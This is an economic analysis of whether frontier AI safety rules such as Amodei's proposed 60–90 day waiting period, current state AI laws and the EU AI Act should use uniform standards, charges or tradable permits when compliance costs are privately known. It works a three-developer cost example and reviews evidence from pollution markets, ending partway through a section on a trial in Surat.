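# Uniform Safety Standards Across Competing AI Developers When Compliance Costs Are Private

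## The question and the rules it is asked about

A uniform safety standard requires the same level of precaution from every company it covers. Governments apply such standards to cars, medicines and factory smoke, and in the last few years legislators have begun to write rules for *frontier developers*, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. A single standard is simple to state and treats rivals alike, but it can waste money because a precaution that costs one company little may cost another much more, and usually only the company knows how much. Economists have studied this problem for pollution, comparing uniform standards with a charge on each unit of pollution and with markets in pollution permits. It is less settled how far their results apply to a handful of AI developers in a race.

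On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a uniform rule of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation for frontier AI, including a waiting period. A developer that had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Developers could continue safety work with the new model, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei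 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### What a wait costs, and who could know

For two or three months, the rule deprives a developer of whatever advantage its new model has over its last one as a research tool. The period is the same for every developer, but the loss depends on how much of the developer's research its own models already do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. A company in that position loses much more by setting its best model aside than one whose researchers get little help from AI.

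The leader also loses part of its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the leader's advantage over the next company. Whether a close follower must also wait depends on what "significantly greater" is measured against. A follower that only matches the leader would never have to wait if the comparison is with any existing model, but would wait as the leader does if the comparison is with its own previous model. A small company well behind is exempt because the proposal covers only firms at or near the frontier, according to a summary by the Japanese site Mynavi News. Tech Trenches objects that once such a company gets close, it would face the same testing, embedded evaluator and wait as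 the leaders, with a fraction of their money.

A regulator who wanted these figures would have to ask the developers, and a developer that hopes for a softer rule has a reason to exaggerate. The regulator would also find the answer hard to check. Anthropic recently moved the start of pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Nobody outside the company had seen the November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations suffice. The company's share prospectus had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in October, beside a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This disclosure is fair evidence that a cost exists, but it doesn't show how large the cost is. Evaluators inside the company learn more, but not all of what they learn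 is made public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Diario TI reports that it did so for commercial reasons.

Even the developer can only estimate what a wait cost it, because it can't know exactly what its researchers would have done with the new model in those weeks. But the economic argument requires only that the developer know its cost much better than the regulator does.

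### The problem stated formally

Let there be n developers. Developer i makes *safety effort* sᵢ, meaning whatever it does to reduce risk, counted in units of risk removed. The effort has a *compliance cost* Cᵢ(sᵢ), which takes in everything the developer gives up: staff, computing power, delay, lost sales. The regulator requires a total S and wants the developers to reach it as cheaply as possible:

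minimise C₁(s₁) + C₂(s₂) + … + Cₙ(sₙ)

subject to s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ S, with every sᵢ at least zero.

A regulator who knew every cost function could calculate the answer, called the *least-cost allocation*, and order each developer to do its share. But only developer i knows its cost function Cᵢ, so the regulator has to choose a rule instead. How the developers respond to that rule then determines how much of the work each one does.

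A *uniform standard* requires every developer to supply the same effort, S/n, with no trading. Under a *uniform price*, each developer pays the same charge for every unit of risk it leaves in place and decides how much to remove. With *tradable permits*, the regulator fixes the total risk that may remain, divides it into permits, and lets developers buy and sell them.

The *marginal cost*, the cost of one more unit of safety effort, matters more for comparing these rules than the size of anyone's safety budget. Textbooks usually assume that it rises, since a sensible company takes the cheapest precautions first. Large one-off investments can be an exception. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive training run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Once such a cluster exists, protecting another model in it presumably costs much less than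 protecting the first, while a developer without one must still pay the full cost of building it.

The regulator sets a target because of an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. If thieves copy a model and use it for a cyberattack, the victims bear much of the damage, so a developer that considers only its own finances spends too little on security.

Developers also respond to one another. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each developer, from which none can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome. For example, all the developers might prefer that everyone wait 60 days, but if each would lose by waiting while the others carry on, the equilibrium is that nobody waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate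 of progress, and added that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.

The formulation above adds up the sᵢ, which assumes that a unit of risk removed at one company is worth the same as a unit removed at another. It also makes Cᵢ depend only on sᵢ, so a developer's cost does not change with what its rivals do. That is doubtful when the safety measure is a delay, since waiting probably costs less when competitors wait too. The formulation also assumes that someone can measure the units of risk removed.

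The length of an interruption is a poor measure of how much risk it removes. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are medians from a speculative model, which Lifland thinks somewhat understates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even so, the six-week interruption causes less delay than the 14-day one, and delay is itself only a proxy for risk removed.

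### Two senses of "private"

The word *private* has two meanings in discussions of cost, and the argument depends on both. A *privately known* cost is one that the developer knows but the regulator does not. A *private cost* is the loss to the developer, as opposed to the *social cost*, which is the loss to society as a whole.

A cost can be private in either sense without the other. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its new AI law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That figure is public, and the state receives what the developer pays, so the payment itself doesn't make society poorer. Anthropic's staff transfers are the opposite case. Diario TI reports that dozens of its technical employees have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 are to follow. Only Anthropic can say much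 about what those people would otherwise have produced, and both the company and society lose that output.

The difference becomes large for lost sales. If a customer of the waiting leader buys a similar model from the follower instead, most of the leader's loss is the follower's gain, but the sum of the Cᵢ counts only the loss. The sum can also understate the cost to society, because users who have to wait for a better model bear a loss that appears in no developer's accounts. Developers respond to their private costs, so those costs are useful for predicting how they will behave under a rule, but they are an unreliable measure of what the rule costs society.

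### Reaching a target and choosing one

Finding the cheapest way to remove a given amount of risk requires knowing the costs. Choosing how much risk to remove also requires judging how much harm the remaining risk would do. Amodei and Lifland disagree widely about how much to remove. Amodei holds that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. He estimates that applying a wait of 60 to 90 days to every incremental improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, which he considers helpful but far too little.

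The two men could agree on how best to divide safety effort among developers and still want very different totals. So a finding that one rule reaches S more cheaply than another doesn't show whether S is high enough, though a cheaper rule makes a higher S easier to afford.

### Amodei's principles and the rules now on the books

The waiting period belongs to a set of five principles for legislation, which Lifland quotes at length and Diario TI summarises:

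1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or third parties that they license, test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check that safety practices are adequate and work as described.
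4. A speed limit on self-improvement: the wait of 60 to 90 days.
5. Pacing the frontier: the authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

A rule can prescribe a procedure (test the model, wait 60 days), a disclosure (publish the test results) or a result (keep risk below a stated level). The formal problem, stated in terms of sᵢ and S, is about results. However, only the fifth principle comes close to prescribing a result, and the essay proposes no values for the thresholds.

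Congress has enacted none of this. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment, but none has become law, according to a late 2026 overview by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Amodei wants any federal statute to set a minimum that states may exceed, and the states have acted first.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | What it prescribes |
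|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, and procedures that the developer writes for itself |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | The same kinds of duty, plus an outside audit |
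| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | All providers, with more duties for models that pose systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025 | Disclosure, plus risk-management procedures for the riskiest models |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Procedure |

The other two states based their laws on California's, which covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every such developer, regardless of revenue, must publish basic facts about each new model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists the framework's topics,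 including capability thresholds and protection against theft of the model, but leaves the content to the developer, so two companies can comply with very different levels of safety effort.

Neither document has to state what safety costs the developer, and the law permits redactions to protect trade secrets. The legislature used size instead of cost, and said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A state can at least check revenue, but revenue is only a rough guide to marginal cost, since a rich company may still find the next unit of safety effort expensive.

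New York's law reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the two laws are administered differently. In the version of New York's law that Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* described before the March signing, large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the department's costs, and developers report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days unless there is an imminent danger to life.

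Illinois goes further than either by requiring independent audits of frontier developers above the $500 million line. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and they judge whether the company substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. These audits test a developer's conduct against its legal duties, including the framework it wrote for itself, but do not measure how much risk remains.

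The European Union's AI Act covers more companies than California's law. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the EU requires developers to give regulators directly disclosures comparable to those California makes them publish. A European regulator may therefore learn things that the public and rival companies do not know, though the Act does not require companies to disclose their cost functions either.

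The White House accord is not binding. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece opposing self-regulation, describes it as a voluntary commitment by six AI and chip companies. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, rules written for a few similar companies will soon cover a much more varied group, whose compliance costs probably differ more.

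These rules make only paperwork, deadlines and, in Illinois, inspection uniform. None of them sets a total S or any developer's sᵢ, and none puts a price on the risk that a developer leaves in place. A uniform standard in the economist's sense would be new for frontier AI, as would a uniform price or a market in permits.

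## Dividing safety effort at least total cost

Suppose for now that a regulator has set a total S for safety effort and knows what safety costs each developer. Requiring the same amount from every developer could cost more than necessary. If the last unit of safety effort costs one developer $60 million, and another could supply one more unit for $10 million, moving that unit from the first to the second saves $50 million and leaves the total unchanged.

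The argument applies whenever two contributing developers have different marginal costs. If the one with the higher marginal cost does a little less and the other does a little more, total cost falls. In a least-cost allocation, therefore, every contributing developer has the same marginal cost, except one that has already removed all its risk and can't do more even if its marginal cost is lower. A developer whose first unit would cost more than this common level should contribute nothing.

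If developer i starts with rᵢ units of risk, and C′ᵢ is its marginal cost, the condition is:

C′ᵢ(sᵢ) = λ if 0 < sᵢ < rᵢ

C′ᵢ(sᵢ) ≥ λ if sᵢ = 0

C′ᵢ(sᵢ) ≤ λ if sᵢ = rᵢ

The number λ (lambda), called a Lagrange multiplier, is the same for every developer. If the regulator raises S slightly, the least total cost rises by about λ times the increase.

Equalizing marginal costs is sure to minimize total cost only if marginal costs rise with effort. Suppose two developers have 20 units of risk each, and removing s units costs a developer 10s − s²/4, so that each unit costs less than the one before. If both remove 10 units, their marginal costs are equal and the total cost is 150. If one removes 20 and the other none, the total is 100. Here, the division with equal marginal costs is the most expensive way to remove 20 units. A secure computing cluster could create the same problem because it is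 cheap to extend once built.

### Three developers

A, B and C are hypothetical AI developers. Each starts with 20 units of risk, 60 in all, and the regulator wants 30 removed. Removing s units costs a developer cs²/2, in millions of dollars, so its marginal cost is cs, which rises in proportion to the units removed. The developers differ only in c, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C. When A and C have removed the same number of units, C pays six times as much as A to remove another, perhaps because C relies more on its own models for research.

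A uniform standard requires each developer to remove 10 units. This costs A 50, B 100 and C 300, for a total of 450. Their marginal costs are 10, 20 and 60. Moving one unit of effort from C to A saves C 57 and costs A only 10.5, so the total falls by 46.5.

To find the least-cost allocation, set all three marginal costs equal to λ. A's effort is then λ, B's is λ/2 and C's is λ/6, and the three must add up to 30:

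λ + λ/2 + λ/6 = (5/3)λ = 30, so λ = 18.

A removes 18 units at a cost of 162, B removes 9 at a cost of 81, and C removes 3 at a cost of 27. The total is 270, 40% less than under the standard. No further shift would lower the total. For example, moving one unit between A and C, in either direction, would raise it by 3.5.

A regulator could order this division directly, but A would object. Its bill would more than triple, from 50 to 162, only because it is good at safety, so it would benefit from overstating its costs. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, raised the underlying problem for factory smoke. They could not see how a regulator would work out the cheapest set of quotas in practice, since it would need extensive information about every polluter's marginal costs.

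### How much a uniform standard wastes

How much the regulator loses by falling back on a uniform standard depends on how widely the developers' costs differ. For n developers with costs cᵢsᵢ²/2, a standard of S/n each costs

½ (S/n)² (c₁ + … + cₙ) = (S²/2n) × mean(c).

In the least-cost allocation, developer i supplies λ/cᵢ, and λ equals S divided by the sum of the 1/cᵢ. The total cost is therefore

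½ λ² (1/c₁ + … + 1/cₙ) = (S²/2n) ÷ mean(1/c).

Dividing the first total by the second gives the *excess-cost ratio*:

uniform cost ÷ least cost = mean(c) × mean(1/c).

In the three-developer example, mean(c) is 3 and mean(1/c) is 5/9, so the ratio is 5/3, the same as 450 divided by 270.

If every developer has the same c, the ratio is c × 1/c = 1 and the uniform standard wastes nothing. Otherwise the ratio is always above 1, because multiplying out the two means gives the average of cᵢ/cⱼ over all ordered pairs of developers, including each developer paired with itself. A developer paired with itself contributes 1. Two developers whose costs differ by a factor of 2 contribute 2 and ½, which average 1.25, and a factor of 6 gives an average of about 3.1. The gap between A and C therefore causes more than two-thirds of the waste in the example. Doubling every developer's costs would not change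 the ratio, so a safety rule can be expensive even if it divides the effort well.

The ratio also stops applying when the target is very strict, because no developer can remove more risk than it has. Once S passes about 33, A has removed all of its 20 units and the other developers must remove the rest. At a target of 45 units, the uniform standard costs about 1.5 times the minimum. At 60, the two costs are equal because every developer must remove all its risk under any rule. A regulator who wants almost no risk to remain therefore gains little from dividing the effort at least cost.

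A regulator who doesn't know the individual costs may still know roughly how much they vary. *Cost Heterogeneity and the Potential Savings from Market-Based Policies* (Newell and Stavins, 2000) gives a rule of thumb for estimating savings from that variation. Let b = 1/c, which measures how strongly a firm responds to a price on its pollution, and let β be the variance of b divided by the square of its mean. If all firms start with equal pollution per unit of output, a price or a permit market saves about 1 − 1/(1 + β) of the cost of requiring the same percentage cut from each. For A, B and C, β is 0.38 and the estimated saving is 28%, well short of the true 40%. The approximation uses only the mean and the variance, and the three developers' costs lie too far apart for it to be accurate.

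Newell and Stavins also know of no policy that requires every firm to cut the same quantity, which would be unreasonable for firms of different sizes. Real standards usually limit pollution per unit of output or require the same percentage cut from every firm. The distinction makes no difference in the example because the three developers start with equal risk, so cutting 10 units is a 50% cut for each.

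Regulators also often soften a standard with exemptions. Newell and Stavins point out that these save money only if they ease the burden on firms with high costs, so the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws would save money only if smaller developers tend to have higher marginal costs.

### One charge for every developer

Economists following Arthur Pigou had long proposed instead to charge polluters for each unit of pollution, at a rate equal to the damage done by one more unit. Baumol and Oates thought this impractical because nobody could measure the damage. The right charge also depends on the damage that would remain after everyone had adjusted. In their illustration, a factory's smoke does 50 cents of damage per unit of output today but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed suitable equipment. The correct charge is 20 cents, but someone would have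 to calculate it before the factory installed the equipment.

Baumol and Oates proposed that a public authority first choose an acceptable level of pollution and then set a single charge high enough to reach it. They admitted that the chosen level would be somewhat arbitrary, and they recommended the method only where the harm is clearly large and feasible cuts in pollution would reduce it significantly. According to the history *Efficiency without optimality*, Allen Kneese and Blair Bower first suggested uniform charges of this kind in 1968, and Baumol and Oates later supported the idea theoretically.

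Suppose the regulator charges each developer 18 for every unit of risk it leaves in place. A developer that removes s units pays cs²/2 for the safety effort and 18 × (20 − s) in charges. It gains by removing another unit as long as this costs less than 18, so it stops where cs = 18, at s = 18/c. A removes 18 units, B removes 9 and C removes 3. This is the least-cost allocation, and the regulator achieves it without asking developers about their costs.

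Baumol and Oates prove the general result by comparing a planner's problem of minimising total cost with a single firm's problem of minimising its own cost, including the charge. The conditions for a minimum are the same in both problems when the charge equals λ.

A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion. Let sᵢ* be the effort that developer i chooses when the charge is t. Since it chose the cheapest option, any other effort sᵢ would cost it at least as much:

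Cᵢ(sᵢ*) + t(rᵢ − sᵢ*) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ) + t(rᵢ − sᵢ).

Add up these inequalities for all the developers, and consider only alternatives with the same total effort. The charges then come to the same sum on both sides and cancel, leaving

C₁(s₁*) + … + Cₙ(sₙ*) ≤ C₁(s₁) + … + Cₙ(sₙ).

So whatever total a uniform charge produces, no other division could reach that total at lower cost. This holds even if marginal costs fall as a developer removes more, but then there may be no charge that produces the total the regulator wants. The two developers with costs of 10s − s²/4 would remove nothing at any charge below 5 and everything at any charge above 5. A regulator who wanted them to remove 20 of their 40 units could not rely on any charge to achieve that.

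The theorem makes few assumptions about firms' goals. It covers monopolists, and firms that pursue growth or market share instead of profit, as long as each firm produces its chosen output at the lowest cost and cannot influence the prices of its inputs. This makes it easier to apply to AI, where developers may well care more about their market position than about this year's profit.

However, Baumol and Oates hold each firm's output constant and count only what it spends on inputs, whereas compliance cost as defined for AI developers also includes delay and lost sales. A developer intent on market share will count a lost sale as a bigger loss than the forgone profit, so it will do less to avoid the charge. The charge then minimises the sum of the costs as the developers weigh them.

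The charge also transfers 540 from the developers to the government. A leaves 2 units of risk in place and pays 36, B leaves 11 and pays 198, and C leaves 17 and pays 306. Society as a whole loses only the 270 spent on safety, because the government receives the charge. But when their safety spending is included, the three developers pay 198, 279 and 333, each more than under the uniform standard, so all three would prefer the standard even though it wastes 180. The regulator could remove this objection by returning the revenue as a fixed payment of 180 to each developer, provided that the payment did not depend on how much risk the developer left in place.

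### Permits instead of a charge

The regulator can also fix the total amount of risk and let the developers find the price. It wants 30 units of risk to remain, so it issues 30 permits, each allowing one unit, and gives 10 to each developer. If nobody trades, each developer has to remove 10 units, which is the same outcome as under the uniform standard.

But they have good reason to trade. With one more permit, C could skip its tenth unit of effort and save 57, while A could give up a permit and carry out an eleventh unit for 10.5. Any price between 10.5 and 57 leaves both better off. Tietenberg (2003) describes the general case, in which the seller earns more by selling the permit than by using it, and the permit is worth more to the buyer than its price.

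At a market price p, a developer removes risk until its marginal cost reaches p, as it would under a charge, and needs permits for the remaining 20 − p/c units. Together the three developers want 60 − (5/3)p permits. At a price of 12 they want 40, but only 30 exist, so buyers bid the price up to 18, where the three want exactly 30. At that price, A sells 8 permits, B buys 1 and C buys 7.

A earns 144 from the sale, which reduces its net cost from 162 to 18. B spends 81 on safety and 18 on a permit, for a total of 99. C spends 27 on safety and 126 on permits, for a total of 153. All three do better than under the standard, though B gains only 1 because its marginal cost under the standard was 20, close to the market price of 18. No developer can lose from such a market, because each can keep its 10 permits and do what the standard would have required.

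| | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform standard: units removed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Uniform standard: cost | 50 | 100 | 300 | 450 |
| Charge or permits: units removed | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| Charge or permits: spending on safety | 162 | 81 | 27 | 270 |
| Charge of 18, revenue kept by the government: net cost | 198 | 279 | 333 | 810 |
| 10 free permits each: net cost | 18 | 99 | 153 | 270 |

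Free permits give developers the same net costs as a charge whose revenue the government returns in equal fixed shares, because 10 permits at a price of 18 are worth 180. If the government auctioned the permits instead, the developers would pay what they pay under the charge.

The initial allocation changes how much each developer pays but not how many units it removes. If the regulator gave all 30 permits to C, the market price would still be 18 and the developers would still remove 18, 9 and 3 units. But A would now buy 2 permits and B would buy 11, so their net costs would be 198 and 279, while C would gain 207. Baudry (2020) counts this flexibility as an advantage of permit trading, because a government can use the initial allocation to win political support. A government that wanted to protect a smaller developer could therefore give it extra permits instead of weakening the safety requirement.

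Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, gave the formal theory of markets in pollution permits. He began from Kenneth Arrow's result that markets could in principle deal with any external harm if each combination of harm, producer and victim had its own market. But each of those markets would have only one buyer and one seller, and nothing would force them to settle on a competitive price. Permits that many polluters can use avoid this problem because the polluters all trade in the same market.

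*On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) restates a result that Montgomery proved. The regulator limits the concentration of a pollutant at several places and issues permits for each place. A matrix records how much one unit of emissions from source i adds to the concentration at place j. If polluters minimise their costs and the permit markets are competitive, an equilibrium exists and meets the limits at the lowest total cost, whatever the initial allocation of permits. The regulator does not need to know what it costs to reduce pollution.

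The example of A, B and C is the simplest case of this theorem, with one place and equal effects from every source. When effects differ, marginal costs should differ in proportion. If a unit of emissions from C added twice as much pollution as a unit from A at the place where the limit applies, it would be worth paying twice as much to remove the unit from C. Krupnick and colleagues warn that the general system can be very cumbersome for firms, which need permits for every place their emissions reach.

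Montgomery also examined a simpler system, with permits for emissions themselves and a ban on any trade that raised pollution anywhere. Under this system, the market reaches the least-cost outcome only from certain initial allocations, and sometimes from none. Krupnick and colleagues attribute this failure to the ban, which is stricter than necessary. They show that the market reaches the least-cost outcome from every initial allocation if firms may make any trade that keeps pollution within the limits.

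### Finding the right charge

To find the charge of 18 that removes 30 units of risk, the regulator needs to know how much risk the developers together will remove at a given charge, but not each developer's cost. In the example, they remove 5/3 of a unit for every 1 of the charge. A regulator who didn't know this might start with a charge of 12. The developers would then remove 12, 6 and 2 units, leaving the total 10 units short.

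Baumol and Oates suggest setting the charge by trial and error. If the first charge doesn't clean up the river enough, the authority raises it, and soon learns roughly what charge a given target needs. They concede the process is "not costless". Firms have to adapt each time the charge changes, and if they expect changes they will build more flexible plants, which cost more.

The search may never quite end, either. Krupnick and colleagues point out that a regulator who has to divide permits among separate zones must keep adjusting, because the cheapest pattern of emissions changes as firms grow, new ones enter and technology changes. A regulator charging AI developers would probably have to adjust more often, because the cost of setting a model aside changes with every new model.

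Adjusting a pollution charge by trial and error works for a river because the river usually recovers. If the charge is too low, the water is dirty for some months until the authority raises the charge. But if thieves copy a dangerous model while the charge is 12, raising it to 18 does not recover the copy. The increase removes the extra 10 units of risk, though any harm they caused in the meantime may be permanent.

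The regulator may not even learn that its charge is too low. It can measure the oxygen in a river every week, but an excessive risk of a rare catastrophe may produce no visible sign until the catastrophe happens. Trial and error depends on feedback from harmless mistakes, and with risks of this kind, the mistakes that provide feedback are catastrophic.

Starting with too high a charge is safer but more expensive. At a charge of 30, A removes all of its 20 units, B removes 15 and C removes 5. Together they remove 10 units more than the 30-unit target and spend 500 on safety, 230 more than the target requires. Some of this loss is permanent too, since a developer can't recover months of delay after the regulator lowers the charge. The extra spending may be worth it if the harm would be very bad, but it eliminates the saving that was the reason for having a charge, since the uniform standard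 reaches the target for 450.

With permits, the regulator does not have to search, because it sets the total at 30 from the start. But it gives up control of the price, so permits would be expensive if the target were unexpectedly costly to meet. Whether it should fix the total or the price depends on how uncertain the costs are and how quickly the harm grows.

### What the result assumes

Even with the right charge or the right number of permits, the saving from 450 to 270 depends on several conditions:

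- Risk is additive: a unit counts the same whichever developer removes it.
- Somebody can measure safety effort well enough to charge for the risk that remains or to check it against permits, and can make the developers pay or comply.
- Developers take prices as given. None of them chooses its effort or its trades in order to change the charge, the permit price or the prices of its inputs.
- Private cost equals social cost, and a developer's cost does not depend on what its rivals do.
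- Marginal costs rise with effort, or at least some charge exists that produces the required total.

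## What pollution markets saved over uniform standards

In the three-developer example, a uniform price or a permit market reaches the target for 40% less than a uniform standard, but the costs are hypothetical. Economists have also estimated the saving for real polluters, and their forecasts before markets opened were generally much larger than the savings they found afterward.

### Forecasts from simulations

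The first estimates came from computer models because there were hardly any markets to observe. Tietenberg (2010), in *Cap-and-Trade*, wrote that emissions trading had been "little more than an academic curiosity" three decades earlier. A typical model calculated the cost of meeting a pollution target twice, once under uniform rules and once under the least-cost allocation of pollution cuts. Tietenberg summarised ten such studies and concluded that uniform regulation cost far more than necessary, though by one critic's count only one of the ten was empirical.

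The simulated saving also depends on whether the model caps a region's total emissions or limits the concentration of the pollutant in the air. According to Tietenberg's *Tradeable Permits when location matters*, a cap on total emissions is the easiest to model because it needs little detail about where and when each source pollutes. A saving calculated this way may therefore come with dirtier air in some places, which the model doesn't record.

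Newell, Pizer and Shih point out that most estimates of the savings relied on engineers' advance figures for the cost of pollution controls, which may differ from what plants actually spend, and on an idealised version of the uniform rules. They instead used Census Bureau records from 1979 to 1985 of both what plants spent and how much pollution they removed.

Newell and Stavins's rule of thumb, which they derived from the spread of costs, needs much less information. In their 2003 paper, they applied it to nitrogen oxides from American electric utilities and recommended it for identifying policies that deserve closer study. The rule assumes that a market reaches the least-cost allocation, so it cannot show how much of the possible saving a real market will achieve.

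### The American market in sulphur dioxide

The first major test was the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants to 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. It covered the 110 dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Each allowance permitted one ton of emissions. The government gave plants almost all the allowances for free, in proportion to the fuel they burned in 1985–87, and plants could trade them or save them for later years.

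By 1997 an allowance cost about $100, although some forecasts from the time of the law had put the marginal cost of removing a ton as high as $1,500. Senior officials credited trading with the difference. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) found that most of the fall in costs had other causes. For plants that cut emissions by burning low-sulphur coal, marginal costs had fallen by more than half since 1985, with cheaper fuel accounting for about $200 a ton of the drop and technical improvements for almost $50. A uniform limit on emissions per unit of fuel energy would also have let plants benefit from these changes, since they could have chosen their fuel.

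To isolate the effect of trading, Carlson and colleagues estimated marginal cost curves for individual generating units and compared the least-cost allocation with a uniform limit. They estimated that trading could save $250 million a year in the first phase and $784 million a year in the second, or 43% of what the uniform limit would cost. Compared with forcing plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas, trading would have saved almost $1.6 billion, about twice its saving over a uniform limit that let plants choose how to comply.

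These are savings from perfect trading. In practice, the plants spent $280 million more than the least-cost allocation in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996. This excess exceeded the potential saving, so compliance in those two years cost slightly more than it would have under a uniform limit.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, examined 2002, when the programme covered all the large coal plants. They modelled how each of 761 generating units chose among 72 combinations of coal supply and scrubbing, then predicted what the same units would have done under a uniform limit that produced the same total emissions. The market saved about $200 million in 1995 dollars, or about 20% of what the units spent. The saving was about 17% of what the uniform limit would have cost, compared with the 43% that Carlson and colleagues had forecast.

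Chan and colleagues consider $200 million a lower bound on the saving. The units' emissions in 2002 were 40% above the allowances issued to them for that year, so the uniform limit in the comparison is lenient. Comparing a single year also leaves out the benefit of keeping allowances for later. But Chan and colleagues assume that the dirtiest units would have generated as much electricity under the uniform limit as they did under the market. This probably overstates the cost of the limit and hence the saving, so the true saving could be below $200 million.

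Chan and colleagues also estimated that harm to health from the 761 units was $170 million, or only 0.18%, lower under the market than under the uniform limit. Across all the plants in the programme, however, trading increased the harm by $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, compared with a scenario without trading, because allowances moved from sparsely populated western areas to plants upwind of more people in the East. They warn against subtracting this from the $200 million, since the two figures cover different sets of plants. Still, the comparison shows that a saving in compliance costs can come with a loss to people who are not party to the trades.

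Giving allowances away may have had a further social cost. A cap makes allowances scarce and valuable, so free ones are a windfall for existing plants, and this compounds the distortions that taxes already cause. Carlson and colleagues cite an estimate by Goulder, Parry and Burtraw that the extra cost is about as large as the saving from trading. The government could have avoided most of this extra cost by auctioning the allowances and using the revenue to cut taxes on labour.

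### A randomised trial in Surat

The American studies had to estimate what plants would have done under a rule that the government never imposed. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, could observe a comparison group directly. With the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, they designed a market in particulate emissions (soot and dust) for coal-burning factories in and around Surat, a city of 7 million people. They randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left 156 under the existing rules, which required pollution-control equipment and set a uniform limit on the concentration of particulates in flue gas. Every plant in both groups had to install a continuous emissions meter.

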